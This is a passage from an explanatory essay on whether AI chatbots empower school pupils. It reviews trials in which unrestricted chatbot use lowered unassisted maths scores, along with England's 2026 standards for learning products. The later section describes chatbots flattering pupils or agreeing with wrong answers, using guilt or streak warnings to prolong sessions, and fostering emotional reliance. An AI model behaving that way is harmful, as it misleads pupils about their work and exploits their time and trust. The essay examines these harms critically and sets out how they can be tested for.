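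None of these accounts settles what learners should be empowered to do. Gert Biesta, a Dutch philosopher of education, argues that education has three purposes. Qualification gives people the knowledge and skills to do things. Socialisation gives them a place in existing traditions and ways of life. Subjectification, his own term, means becoming the subject of one's own life instead of the object of other people's plans. Nearly all of a school's evidence on a maths chatbot will concern qualification. Biesta also doubts that schools can produce subjectification as an outcome, and engineering somebody into independence does seem odd. If he is right, a test of what pupils can do will always leave out part of what empowerment means.

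### Judging a tool by the experiences it opens up

Barnard and colleagues would instead judge an AI tool by whether it widens pupils' access to experiences that research has linked to their development: personalised instruction, complex problem-solving, meaningful collaborative projects, substantive discussion and sustained relationships with educators. They reason that the evidence on these experiences, unlike evidence from a trial of one product, doesn't become outdated when a company updates its software.

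This criterion can detect harm that an exam would miss. Suppose the chatbot classes do as well as the others in the end-of-term exam, but now spend two lessons a week silently at screens instead of discussing methods. The criterion also works for tools that pupils never use, such as timetabling software that frees an hour for group projects.

The research behind it is uneven. Much of it comes from Barnard Gonzalez and colleagues, who searched for experimental and quasi-experimental studies of how schools build ten capacities, from academic knowledge to managing boredom and anxiety. They also ran focus groups with eight students, eight educators and eight caregivers. They found several randomised trials supporting tutoring and formative assessment (checking pupils' understanding during a course to guide the teaching), but the evidence for whole-school project work and autonomy-supportive reforms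 is often small-scale or correlational. Their list of five experiences includes autonomy-supportive learning, which is missing from the list above, so a school using the shorter list might never ask whether a chatbot gives pupils more say.

A bigger difficulty is that the AI version of an experience may not be the same experience. Barnard Gonzalez and colleagues report that personalised teaching works particularly well when the pupil has a sustained human relationship with the tutor. A chatbot that adapts its questions to the pupil looks like personalised teaching but lacks that relationship, so a school can't infer from studies of human tutors whether it will have the same effect.

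Access also doesn't guarantee use. Perkins uses the term "fingertip effect" for the belief, which he considers false, that people will take advantage of a support just because it is there. Students with word processors could have restructured their essays, but they mostly corrected spelling and made small edits. He also describes the Geometric Supposer, a program he admires, which let pupils draw a construction and repeat it on new triangles to test a conjecture. Many pupils didn't see what there was to explore, and many teachers didn't know how to show them.

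The access criterion is therefore better for ruling products out than for approving them. A school needs no trial to reject a chatbot that opens up none of these experiences. If a chatbot seems to open them up, somebody still has to check the results. Barnard and colleagues accept this when they call for studies that measure achievement without the tool. In one maths trial they describe, pupils who practised with a general-purpose chatbot did worse in the closed-book exam than pupils who had no AI, even though they had done better during practice.

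### The argument about taking the tool away

The strictest view of which results matter is that a system empowers learners only if they can do more once it is gone. The argument for it has four premises:

1. To empower a learner is to give her a lasting increase in what she can do.
2. An ability that depends on a tool does not last, because the tool will not always be there.
3. An ability that depends on a tool belongs to the learner and the tool together, and not to the learner.
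4. Taking the tool away shows what the learner can do by herself.

So a system empowers a learner only if she can do more after losing it than she could have done if she had never used it.

If either the premise about lasting or the premise about belonging is true of a tool, the abilities that depend on that tool don't count, so an objector has to refute both. The argument is attractive because it rules out a chatbot that simply hands over answers.

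Perkins and Salomon, two of the psychologists who separated effects with a technology from effects of it, would probably not accept the whole argument. Perkins complains that schools overvalue the "person-solo" and neglect the "person-plus", meaning a person together with her notes, tools and colleagues. He thinks schools should teach the art of using such supports well. Salomon, in *Salomon on Distributed Cognition*, wants education to build the ability to offload tasks onto technology and other people, as well as competencies that depend less on them.

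### Four cases that strain it

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers would reject the premise about belonging. In *The Extended Mind*, they argue that if a process would count as thinking when it happened inside the head, it also counts when part of it happens outside. Their main example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, while another visitor, Inga, remembers it. The notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so they conclude that he believed the museum was at that address even before he looked. On their view, taking the notebook away is like removing part of his brain, so it would be the wrong way to measure his abilities.

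A chatbot is a worse candidate than a notebook for being part of a learner's mind. Clark and Chalmers note that Otto consults his notebook constantly, can easily access it, trusts its contents automatically and has consciously accepted them in the past, though they are unsure whether the last condition is necessary. A pupil's revision notes meet these conditions fairly well. A chatbot's solution to a new equation meets them poorly, because the pupil has never considered it before, and trusting it automatically is the habit that schools try to prevent.

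However, Clark and Chalmers list these features for beliefs. For a process such as calculation, they mainly require that the tool be reliably available, and a chatbot on a phone the learner always carries comes close. The school's chatbot does not, since the school can cancel it, the company can change the model overnight, and pupils may lose their accounts when they leave at 16. The premise therefore holds only in a narrower form, that an ability that depends on a tool is not the learner's own unless the tool is reliably available and under her control.

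The premise that people will lose access to their tools fits the pocket calculator poorly. Clark and Chalmers asked what would follow if people always carried one, and now most adults do, on their phones. Few of them are worse off for having forgotten long division. A calculator is also under its owner's control and does the same thing every time, so it passes the narrower test of belonging. It seems to empower people even though they can do no more without it than before, and perhaps a little less.

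But a calculator leaves its user to decide what to calculate. Someone splitting a bill of £86.40 between six people has to know to divide, and that an answer of £144 means she has misplaced the decimal point. Perkins argues that people should keep this kind of knowledge, which includes strategies for solving problems and standards for justifying an answer, in their heads. They need it from moment to moment and in many places, it changes slowly, and there isn't much of it to remember. Formulas can stay in a book. A chatbot can take over the strategy as well as the sums, because its user can type in the whole problem without thinking about division.

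Perkins also reports that slow recall of basic arithmetic holds some pupils back and that timed drill can cure it, so some pupils still need to practise some arithmetic even when they have a calculator. The calculator example shows that pupils can safely leave some skills to a dependable tool, as long as they can direct it themselves and have the basic skills on which later learning relies.

Screen readers, which read aloud what is on a computer screen, are a problem for the premise that removing a tool shows what a learner can do. Imagine a blind pupil who studies history with one for a year. Her teacher then turns it off and gives her a printed exam. She scores nothing, just as she would have a year earlier, so by that premise the screen reader did nothing for her. That conclusion is absurd, because she couldn't read the questions without the screen reader, so the exam didn't test her knowledge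 of history. Sen's idea of capability gives the right answer because it doesn't require an ability to survive the loss of equipment, so a person who gets around by wheelchair counts as able to get around.

Whether a fair test should withdraw a screen reader depends on which skill the teacher is trying to build. In a history lesson, the test should withdraw help with history but let the pupil keep the screen reader, which should be withdrawn only when the lesson is on reading print. Exempting screen readers in every case would be a mistake, since a sighted six-year-old could use one to avoid learning to read. Teachers may disagree about some cases, such as a dyslexic pupil who listens to a novel in an English lesson.

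The last case is a 16-year-old who can write decent French but has a chatbot do her French homework because she would rather spend the evening practising the drums. Her French will probably be worse at the end of the year than if she had never had the chatbot. If empowerment consists only of being able to do more, as the argument assumes, the chatbot has not empowered her. But she has more control over her evenings, and having a say is a kind of power too. Sen distinguishes having a freedom from using it. Somebody who fasts and somebody who starves both go without food, but only the person fasting could have eaten. The girl is like the person fasting as long as she can still write French. But skills fade with disuse, so she can't make this choice for years and keep the ability.

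A pupil who never learned any French isn't choosing in the same sense. Even the girl who plays the drums may not know what she is giving up. *Using the Outside World to Save on Brainpower*, a Neuroscience News article on a review by the psychologists Risko and Gilbert, reports that people offload mental work when they believe it is more efficient than using their own abilities, and that these beliefs are sometimes wrong. Hart and Brando, drawing on Sen, argue that a child's right to choose should come with the capacity to understand the choice's negative consequences. They say an adult should overrule a three-year-old who wants to wear summer clothes in the snow, but that a teenager's judgement deserves more deference.

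Offloading is compatible with empowerment when the learner both understands what she is giving up and either already has the skill or could learn it later without much difficulty. A 12-year-old who offloads her algebra is unlikely to meet these conditions, since so much later maths depends on it.

### A working definition

A system empowers a learner if it lastingly improves what she can do, understand and decide for herself, in the skills that must be her own. A school can check this by withdrawing the system's help with those skills, keeping any support she needs to access the task, and comparing her with similar pupils who never had the system. Confidence may help her become empowered, but neither confidence nor better homework is part of the definition. A school can still buy a chatbot just to improve homework, as long as it doesn't call the result empowerment.

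Learners need four kinds of skill. They need the basic skills that later work in the subject relies on. They need to recognise what kind of problem they face, choose a method and give reasons for it. They need to notice when an answer is wrong, whether it is their own or a machine's. And they need to decide what to work on, when to get help and when to refuse it. In the maths classes, a pupil should be able to handle small numbers and minus signs in her head, turn a word problem into an equation, and check that x = 5 solves 3x + 5 = 20 by substituting it. She should also be able to tell which topics she is weak on. She can leave multiplying long decimals to a calculator.

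Somebody has to fill in the details for each subject and age, but it shouldn't be the company that sells the chatbot, which would be tempted to name whatever its product already improves. Philosophers disagree about how to do it. Martha Nussbaum proposes a list of central capabilities that every society should secure for its members, while Sen prefers to leave the choice to public discussion. *Two Versions of the Capability Approach* (DeCesare, 2011) contrasts their views and discusses what the difference means for democratic education.

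For schools, something between the two seems right. Curriculum bodies and subject teachers are best placed to know which skills later work depends on, so they should name the basic ones and publish their reasons so that parents and pupils can dispute them. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child also entitles pupils to express their views on all matters that affect them, with guidance from adults that suits their evolving capacities. Hart and Brando warn against the opposite mistake of treating children as competent whatever their age. A teacher could reasonably let a 12-year-old choose which problems to practise but refuse to let her drop algebra. An adult taking the same course for her own interest can drop whatever she likes.

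## Whether learners can do more once the AI is gone

Under the working definition, a chatbot empowers pupils only if, after using it, they can do more on their own than similar pupils who never had it. Researchers check this with a withdrawal test. This is a randomised controlled trial in which some pupils practise with an AI tool and others practise without it, and then all of them sit the same assessment without AI.

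How much the result means depends on the study's design. A control group with only a textbook is easier to beat than one whose software already shows worked solutions. An exam that repeats the practice problems with new numbers is easier than one with unfamiliar problems. An exam taken the same afternoon as the practice doesn't measure what pupils will remember a month later.

### A maths trial in Turkey

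*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, reports the best-known withdrawal test, which took place in a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023 and was published in the journal PNAS in 2025. About 1,000 pupils in grades 9 to 11 (roughly ages 14 to 17) took part in four 90-minute sessions, which together covered about 15% of the term's maths. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic the class had already studied. Pupils then practised on problems written by teachers and sat a closed-book exam in which every problem closely matched a practice problem. Both the practice and the exam counted towards their grades.

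The classes differed only in what they had during practice. Some had their textbook and notes. Others also had a laptop with GPT Base, a chatbot much like the ChatGPT of the time. A third group had GPT Tutor, which used the same model, GPT-4, with much longer instructions. For each problem, teachers supplied the correct solution and common mistakes, with advice on how to respond. The model was instructed to ask what the pupil had done so far, give only enough help to get her unstuck, and never hand over the full solution. For example, if a pupil had made no progress on a problem about parallel lines, it was supposed to start by asking what she knew about their slopes.

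| Practised with | Practice mark (out of 100) | Exam mark without AI (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

These marks are adjusted for pupils' earlier grades and for differences between teachers, graders and sessions. GPT Base raised practice marks by 48% but lowered exam marks by 17%. That is a loss of 5.4 marks, or about 0.2 SD, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. GPT Tutor raised practice marks by 127%, but exam marks were about the same as the control group's. Given the margin of error, it could have raised exam marks by about two, but hardly more.

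GPT Base made pupils worse at maths, but a school that looked only at practice marks would conclude that it had improved their maths by half. Buying the chatbot that raised practice marks most would not have helped, because that was GPT Tutor, and its pupils learned no more than those with a textbook. The brochure for the maths chatbot relies on the same indicator when it promises more correct homework.

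Pupils who had used GPT Base did worse than the control group but didn't think so, and those who had used GPT Tutor wrongly believed that they had done better. Pooling the results hides the problem too. *LLAMA LIMA* (2026), a regularly updated meta-analysis (a statistical combination of many studies) of AI in maths learning, combines 24 effects from the Turkish trial into a single figure of 0.03 standard deviations, which would suggest to a reader that the AI had made almost no difference.

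### Open access does not always do harm

The loss has also been found in adults using a newer model. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people, two on fractions and one on reading. In the second experiment, 585 Americans took a short pretest and then attempted fourteen fraction problems. About half had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first eleven, and it was removed without warning before the last three. They solved 71% of the last three, against 77% in the control group, an effect of -0.20 SD.

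In Liu and colleagues' first experiment the gap was much wider, 57% against 74%, but that result is less reliable. They dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and a weak participant could pass that filter by copying from the AI. They kept 97% of the AI group but only 74% of the control group, so the two groups were probably no longer alike. The second experiment avoided this problem by using the pretest as the filter.

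*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found the opposite among 211 undergraduates at an American college. Students had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words. A randomly chosen group could use ChatGPT in a browser tab. Everyone then answered five questions without notes or AI, and returned about a week later for another test and essay, both without AI. On the first test, students who had used ChatGPT scored 6.7 percentage points (0.27 SD) above the control group's 56.3%. A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead, and their second essays were better in style and more relevant to the question.

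Among 105 university students in Spain, however, open access to a chatbot did harm again. In *Access Timing as Scaffolding*, Rotter, Benazet i Montobbio and Hernández-Leo (2026) had the students read three short texts on social media and self-image and answer questions on each. After a drawing game meant to clear their short-term memory, the students answered similar questions without AI. Those who had been free to use a chatbot throughout averaged 4.03 out of 8, and those who never had one averaged 5.25, a gap of about 0.6 standard deviations. The design may have exaggerated this gap, because the experimenters strongly encouraged students to use the chatbot and assigned conditions to nine whole workshop sessions, so a sleepy or lively session could shift a group's average.

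The kind of task probably explains much of the disagreement. In Turkey, pupils were supposed to learn by working through the problems, so they learned less when a chatbot solved the problems for them. Contractor and Reyes's students had to learn about a new topic, and 57% of those in the AI group asked the chatbot to explain concepts. They spent 12% less time on writing and 10% more on reading and searching. Writing less did little harm to their results because the test was about the topic.

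How people used the chatbot also seems to matter, although the evidence is weaker than it looks. Contractor and Reyes classify 49% of AI users as working with the AI, mostly by asking for explanations, and 32% as having it do the work. The first group still had their test gains a week later, while the second group's essays lost all the quality that AI had added. In Liu and colleagues' AI group, the 61% who mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the last three problems, compared with 76% for those who asked for hints.

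But people chose how to use the AI. The 37 people in that experiment who reported not using it had almost the same practice as the control group, yet they solved 89% of the last problems, compared with 77% for the control group. They must already have been more able or more motivated, even though the pretest didn't show it. Some of the gap between those who asked for answers and those who asked for hints may have the same cause.

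### Tutors that hold back answers

GPT Tutor did no harm, but a school that pays for a tutor wants its pupils to learn more than they would from a textbook. Results on whether AI tutors achieve this vary widely. Contractor and Reyes describe one trial in which guided AI use raised unassisted scores by 0.86 SD, and another in which guided access lowered them by 0.12 SD, a difference that was not statistically significant.

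Pupils may need a reason to use a tutor properly. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with more than 6,000 pupils, aged about 11 to 14, in and around Chattanooga, Tennessee. All of them spent one lesson on the same software, which had videos and practice problems. The study randomly assigned some pupils an AI tutor, which gave hints on the first step and led them through their mistakes. The others saw a worked solution when they got something wrong. The study separately randomized whether pupils had to get three answers in a row right before moving on. Pupils under this mastery rule gain little by getting an answer out of the tutor, since they still have to solve the next problem.

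A week later the pupils took a four-question test without the tutor. Neither the mastery rule nor the AI tutor improved test results by itself, although the rule had made pupils 29 percentage points more likely to reach three in a row. Among pupils who had both, 40.2% correctly answered the question on the main exercise, compared with 37.0% of those who had only the rule. If the tutor had no effect, a gap that large would turn up about one time in 15. It is therefore plausible but unproven that AI tutoring works when combined with a mastery rule.

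The trial is more informative about how the tutor changed practice. Under the mastery rule, pupils with the tutor were 8.5 percentage points more likely than those without it to get their next attempt right after a mistake. But they took nearly three minutes longer to get back to a correct answer, so they reached fewer problems in a 50-minute lesson.

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a far longer trial in the same school district, which followed 18 middle schools for two years. In randomly chosen year groups, pupils who were behind in maths used Khan Academy with Khanmigo, set to coach rather than give answers, during their daily remedial sessions. Other year groups had their usual remedial teaching, often with software that had no AI tutor. The programme raised scores by 0.06 to 0.08 SD over a school year, and by perhaps 0.14 SD for a pupil who took part for all of the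 second year. Oreopoulos and Low point out that these gains are similar to those from Khan Academy practice without AI.

The likely reason is that pupils rarely talked to the tutor. Nearly all of them tried it, but the median pupil messaged it in only 17% of the sessions in which she made a mistake. Most messages were just answers or clicks on suggested prompts, and 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Even a tutor that is well designed to make pupils think can have little effect if they rarely use it.

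The most encouraging result for schools comes from a trial that Google's LearnLM team and its partner Fab AI ran in 48 maths classrooms in Sierra Leone. For eight weeks, teachers used Guided Learning, a mode of Google's Gemini chatbot, in half of their weekly lessons. Pupils worked in pairs towards objectives set by their teacher, with prepared prompts and class discussion, while the control classes had ordinary lessons. In a Stanford review from November 2026, Walker, Fesler and colleagues report a gain of 0.258 SD among the 1,423 pupils analysed. The trial doesn't show how much of this gain came from the chatbot and how much from the rest of the package. About a fifth of the 1,763 enrolled pupils are missing from the analysis.

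### Why pupils do worse alone

Bastani and colleagues considered two explanations for the loss in Turkey. GPT Base could have misled pupils with wrong answers, or pupils could have copied its answers instead of working through the problems themselves. The pupils' most common message was "What is the answer?" When the researchers sent that message ten times for each of the 57 practice problems, GPT Base answered correctly only 51% of the time.

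Even so, GPT Base's errors don't seem to have caused the loss. Its users did worse on practice problems where it tended to reason wrongly, but the researchers found no further loss on the matching exam problems. Pupils should also have found slips in arithmetic easier to catch than faulty reasoning, yet both lowered their practice marks by similar amounts, which suggests that pupils weren't reading the solutions. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the assistant had the correct solution to every problem in advance, and the people who used it still did worse afterwards. A more accurate chatbot will therefore not prevent the loss, and may even give pupils a better reason to copy.

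That leaves lost practice as the simplest explanation, and there are signs of it outside experiments too. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian and colleagues, 2026) analyses 3.2 million interactions with ALEKS, a maths platform whose owner, McGraw Hill, employs four of the researchers. Some ALEKS problems are plain text, which a student can easily paste into a chatbot, while others depend on graphs. According to Walker and colleagues, older students spent less time on text problems relative to graph problems after ChatGPT came out, but only when unsupervised. On later supervised questions, their odds of getting text problems right fell by about 25% relative to graph problems. Chatbot use is an inference here, but it's hard to think of anything else that would affect only one kind of problem, and only in unsupervised work.

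A second proposed cause is "metacognitive laziness", which the OECD warns about. Metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking, such as planning how to tackle a problem or noticing that one hasn't understood. A pupil who is lazy in this sense leaves the planning and checking to the chatbot, as well as the sums. If this were a separate cause, pupils who had used AI should misjudge their own answers even when they had practised as much as everyone else.

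The most direct evidence comes from Rotter and colleagues, who asked students whether they thought each of their eight final answers was right. Students who'd had the chatbot throughout were right about 5.17 of their answers on average, against 5.84 for those who never had it. But the chatbot group had asked it for summaries of the texts, so they had probably read less, and people who know less about a topic tend to be worse at judging their answers on it. The groups did not differ on a questionnaire about how they manage their thinking when they work with AI. So the experiment does not distinguish laziness from lost practice.

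Liu and colleagues propose that people who are used to instant answers also lose the will to keep trying. Participants could skip problems, and wrong answers carried no penalty. In the first experiment, those who had lost access to the AI skipped 20% of the final problems, against 11% in the control group. In the better-designed second experiment, the figures were 10% and 7%, a difference that could be due to chance. Skipping is also an ambiguous sign, because people may skip a problem when they have given up or when they never learned the method.

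False confidence is the weakest explanation for the immediate loss. The Turkish pupils were too optimistic, but Rotter and colleagues' students overestimated their scores by about the same amount with the chatbot (1.28 questions) as without it (1.34). In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, students who had used AI predicted its effect on their scores fairly accurately, while those who had not used it overestimated the effect. A pupil who wrongly believes that she understands fractions may not revise them, but she has little time to revise before a same-day exam anyway. False confidence could matter a great deal over a term, but none of these trials has tracked pupils' revision.

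### England's rules against offloading

The Department for Education extended its standards in January 2026 with these worries in mind. It wants developers to make every effort to prevent "cognitive deskilling", and calls the rules a minimum that it may extend as evidence comes in. Under the standards, a product for learners should ask for a first step, or for the learner's current understanding, before it explains anything. It should start with hints or partial steps, add detail gradually, and show a full solution only after a genuine attempt. Switching from a coaching mode to one where full answers are easier to get should involve some friction or require a teacher's approval. Products should also detect and report signs of offloading, including clicking to reveal a solution, pasting text into an answer box and accepting an auto-completion that fills in most of the answer.

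The evidence for starting with hints is mixed. GPT Tutor gave hints and did no harm, but it also had the teachers' solutions and lists of common mistakes, so the trial cannot show which of these features protected pupils. It was also stricter than the English rule, since it never gave the full solution.

Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Impact and Underlying Pathways of Sequenced AI feedback*, tested hints more directly, with 199 American college students recruited online. The students did 13 tasks on combining words and pictures in teaching materials, and GPT-5 commented on their answers. Half got the correct answer and an explanation right after their first attempt. The other half got encouragement and hints first, and the answer only if they were still wrong on the next try. On a test out of 20, the students who got immediate answers scored 11.24 and those who got hints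 first scored 10.40.

The hints group felt more encouraged and more independent, and reported more mental effort. They also submitted three or more answers on more tasks, and students who did so on many tasks scored lower, perhaps because they were guessing. Feeling more independent did not mean that students had learned more, which is a reason not to judge a tutor by students' reports.

Cao and colleagues found that, after an attempt, a full explanation taught these adults more than a hint. Everyone in the experiment had to submit an answer before getting any feedback, so the result doesn't support chatbots that give answers on request. They cite older research in which explanations with the correct answer helped weaker learners most. This makes sense, because a hint is most useful to someone who nearly understands. A 12-year-old who has no idea what an equation is may need to see one solved,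 so the Department's ban on complete worked examples by default looks too strict for her.

The explanation that learners need to make a genuine attempt fits more of the evidence, though no trial here establishes it. Rotter and colleagues had software decide when a third group of students could use the chatbot. They had trained it to favour students who had already struggled and to avoid early access. This group scored 5.11, about the same as students with no access (5.25) and well above those with constant access (4.03). But 43% of the group never used the chatbot, so the result may only show that less AI did less harm.

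Other trials found no benefit from waiting. Walker and colleagues describe one by Fischer and colleagues in which 334 German students studied economics with a chatbot, and those who had to wait ten minutes for it did worse than those who didn't. In another, by Singh and colleagues, 97 American graduate students learned about as much whether or not they had to write their own debugging hints before seeing the AI's. These results may not apply to children who attempt a problem before getting help, because the first trial tested waiting rather than attempting a problem and the second tested graduate students.

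Some products already work this way. On Khan Academy, pupils can discuss the correct answer with the AI tutor once they have submitted their own attempt (Udeshi and colleagues, 2026, *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education*). They can also open prewritten hints and worked examples while they work, so they don't need the AI to get the solution. Developers also have to decide what counts as a genuine attempt, because a pupil can type any number into the box to unlock the solution. In the Khanmigo trial, pupils readily sent bare answers.

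None of these trials tested friction between modes or approval by a teacher. The logging rule is also untested, because nobody has compared pupils whose teachers received offloading reports with pupils whose teachers did not. Still, the trials show that such logs would contain useful information. Bastani and colleagues could tell from the messages that most GPT Base users were asking for answers, while many GPT Tutor users were asking for help or attempting the problem.

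A school would have to read the reports with care. Pasted text may be something the pupil wrote in another program. A pupil who doesn't ask the school's chatbot for answers may be thinking hard, using ChatGPT on her phone, or not doing the work. In the Khanmigo trial, a report of low offloading would mostly have reflected low use of the tool.

The most doubtful part of the English rules is the Department's only example of when an exception might apply, the review of prior knowledge. In the Turkish sessions, teachers were also reviewing topics that the class had already covered. If the maths chatbot gave full solutions whenever pupils were revising, its maker could cite the exception, and the school would be repeating the conditions under which GPT Base did harm. A better exception would cover pupils who are new to a method and need to see an example of it.

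### How long researchers waited

Most of these researchers tested pupils within the hour. The longest delay was 45 days, in a trial by Barcaui that Walker and colleagues summarise. In that trial, 85 Brazilian business students prepared a presentation with or without ChatGPT and later sat a surprise test. The ChatGPT group scored lower, but this may be because they spent only 3.2 hours preparing, compared with 5.8 hours for the others.

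| Trial | Time with the AI | Gap before the unassisted test |
|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Practice in four 90-minute sessions | None: same session |
| Liu and colleagues | 10 to 15 minutes | None |
| Cao and colleagues | About 20 to 40 minutes | None |
| Rotter and colleagues | Three short reading tasks | One drawing game |
| Contractor and Reyes | Up to 35 minutes | None, then about a week |
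| Oreopoulos and colleagues | One lesson | About a week |
| Barcaui | Preparing one presentation | 45 days |
| Oreopoulos and Low | Two school years | No withdrawal: pupils kept the tutor between tests |

Walker and colleagues conclude that researchers have not yet shown that AI tools produce long-term learning gains. The gains that have lasted did so for between three days and a week. Researchers also don't know whether the losses last. The Turkish pupils who fell behind may have caught up when their teachers next covered the topic, or fallen further behind as later topics built on it. Liu and colleagues worry that small losses from daily use could add up, but a 15-minute experiment can't test this.

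Long withdrawal tests are hard to run. Pupils in the control group can open ChatGPT at home, teachers reteach whatever pupils did badly on in the exam, and a school that likes a product doesn't want to switch it off. The Khanmigo trial lasted two years partly because nobody had to give anything up. Under the plan for the maths chatbot, pupils would use it for a term and sit a closed-book paper three weeks after the school switches it off. That follow-up would be longer than any in the table except Barcaui's. A trial with one year group could detect only a large effect, but several schools following the same plan could measure something that none of these trials has.

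## Dependence, manipulation and monitoring

A chatbot could pass a withdrawal test and still be bad for pupils. By the end of term, a 13-year-old might solve more equations alone than she would have without the chatbot. But she might also talk to it until midnight, want its approval before she hands anything in, and tell it things she used to tell a friend, while her school receives a weekly summary of how upset she seems. Under the working definition, an empowered learner can notice when an answer is wrong and decide when to get help and when to refuse it. A product can weaken both abilities while raising her marks, and a maths exam would not detect the loss.

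### Four harms and what they resemble

Emotional reliance is a need for a chatbot's company or approval that crowds out other people or makes it hard to stop using the chatbot. Regular use alone is a habit. A pupil who practises with a chatbot at seven every evening has a habit if she can skip it without much trouble when her cousins visit. If an evening without the chatbot leaves her anxious, she is emotionally reliant on it.

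Sycophancy means praising or agreeing with users to please them, whether or not they are right. Ordinary encouragement depends on what the pupil did. "You checked your answer and caught the minus sign" is informative because it would be false if she hadn't checked, whereas "Brilliant!" after every attempt tells her nothing about her work. A tester can check for sycophancy by submitting the wrong solution x = 15 to 3x + 5 = 20, insisting that it is right, and seeing whether the chatbot agrees.

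Manipulation is harder to identify when a product prolongs use, because good tutors prolong lessons too. A tutor who asks one more question when a pupil wants to stop may have noticed that she hasn't understood. Prolonging use becomes manipulation when a company wants the pupil's time whether or not she is learning, or gets it by bypassing her judgement. For example, a chatbot might make her feel guilty for leaving or warn her that she will lose a 20-day streak.

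Monitoring resembles ordinary classroom supervision, but it turns into surveillance as it becomes more constant, less visible to pupils and less connected with their work. When a teacher walks between the desks looking at pupils' work, they can see her, and she soon forgets most of what she saw. Software can record every message at any hour, keep the record, and draw conclusions about a pupil's mood that the pupil never hears about.

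### What England asks of products

The Department for Education addressed these harms in the standards it added in January 2026. Products for learners should not imply that they have emotions, consciousness or an identity. They should use phrases like "this system generates suggestions from curriculum data" instead of "I think", and avoid names and avatars that suggest a person. Short, clearly marked roleplay is an exception, so a chatbot for practising French may play a waiter. Products should not draw pupils into personal topics. They need default time limits, with prompts to take a break and a hard limit that ends the session until a teacher or administrator resets it.

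Products should also monitor for signs of distress, such as mentions of self-harm, phrases like "no one will help", a sharp rise in night-time use or repeated refusal to end a session. They should then direct the pupil to human help and, where necessary, alert the school's designated safeguarding lead, the member of staff responsible for child protection. The rules on manipulation, which also apply to the planning assistant, prohibit flattery, unjustified confidence, guilt, pressure to keep up with peers, and layouts that steer users towards paid options.

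Bridget Phillipson, the education secretary, gave the reasons for the additions when she launched them. She argued in the Department for Education's *Education Secretary speech at Global AI Safety Summit* that AI that mimics social cues can foster "unhealthy levels of trust and disclosure" in children. Chantler-Hicks reported in *AI used in schools should 'detect signs of learner distress'* that Phillipson also referred to well-known cases that had raised fears of a link between chatbots and self-harm.

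Some of these demands are precise enough for a tester to fail a product on them, and others are not.

| Demand | Testable as written? |
|---|---|
| No "I think" outside marked roleplay | Yes: search the transcripts |
| No change in replies when a pupil tries to leave | Yes: say goodbye in many scripted chats and read the answers |
| A published mental health crisis protocol | Yes, but only for whether it exists |
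| A hard time limit that pupils cannot bypass | Partly: the Department gives no length, so eight hours would pass |
| No flattery | Partly: praise for wrong answers fails, but the line between warmth and flattery is unclear |
| No name or avatar that suggests a person | Partly: testers could disagree about a cartoon owl called Max |
| Detection of distress | No: there is no limit on missed cases or false alarms |
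| Alerts about "worrying patterns" | No: one product could report a single sad message and another wait a month |

The missing error rates matter most. Suppose 18 of the school's 900 pupils are in serious distress, and a detector catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. It would flag about 14 pupils who need help and 44 who don't, so three in four alerts would be false. One safeguarding lead could hold 58 conversations in a term, but if the detector produced 44 false alerts every week, she would probably stop reading them by half-term. Some false alarms are easy to predict. A pupil who types "I'm going to fail" during a long, late revision session before an exam shows several signs of distress at once.

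Suppliers can meanwhile declare their own compliance. Nine days after the update, Teachmate (2026), which sells an AI platform for teachers, published a table showing how it says it meets each standard. Its chief executive and chief technology officer had helped the Department develop the standards, so they may well be better informed than most suppliers, but a buyer still has only the company's word that it complies. The Department seems to accept that its wording needs explaining. In its *Call for Submissions*, the University of Oxford's education department asks for imagined examples of products and conversations for an online resource on what the standards mean in practice.

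### Detecting reliance means watching pupils

Finding out whether a pupil relies on a chatbot means tracking how often she uses it and usually also analysing what she writes. The Department says products should do both, and should report how much and in what ways each learner engages, alongside the logs of cognitive offloading. To limit the intrusion, it says teachers should learn how much personal or emotional material a pupil has shared without seeing the material itself. Products should store the minimum data, restrict access to authorised staff and use the information for nothing else. The Department also points suppliers to the children's privacy code, which says they should tell children clearly when they are being monitored.

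Under this compromise, a maths teacher who receives a report of high emotional engagement learns that a pupil has been confiding in the chatbot, but not whether the subject was a pet's death or a violent parent. The pupil has lost some privacy, and the teacher still has to ask her what is wrong.

Monitoring can also drive pupils away. *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (Vu, Shi and Hsu, 2026) reports interviews with 27 American computing students, some of whom found an AI tutor easier to approach because it wouldn't judge them. A pupil who knows that her teacher gets a weekly summary may not ask a question she is ashamed of, or may ask ChatGPT on her phone instead, where nobody at school would notice a crisis.

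The safeguards require different amounts of monitoring. A hard time limit and a ban on human-like personas need no record of what pupils write, and reporting session length only requires timing the sessions. To detect mentions of suicide, software has to scan every message, but staff receive alerts about only a few pupils. An emotional summary of every pupil is much more intrusive, and the standards contain no evidence that such summaries help anyone. The best argument for them is that dependence builds up slowly, so an alert at the first mention of self-harm may come too late. But a teacher who sees that a pupil's sessions have doubled in length can ask her about it without using software to infer her feelings.

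In its guidelines for educators, the European Commission leaves more of this to teachers. It asks whether they have noticed any effect of AI on their students' mood or motivation, including anxiety and dependence, and whether they can offer an alternative to families who are uncomfortable with the data collection. Teachers have the advantage of knowing their students, but they can't observe them outside school.

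### The European ban on inferring emotions

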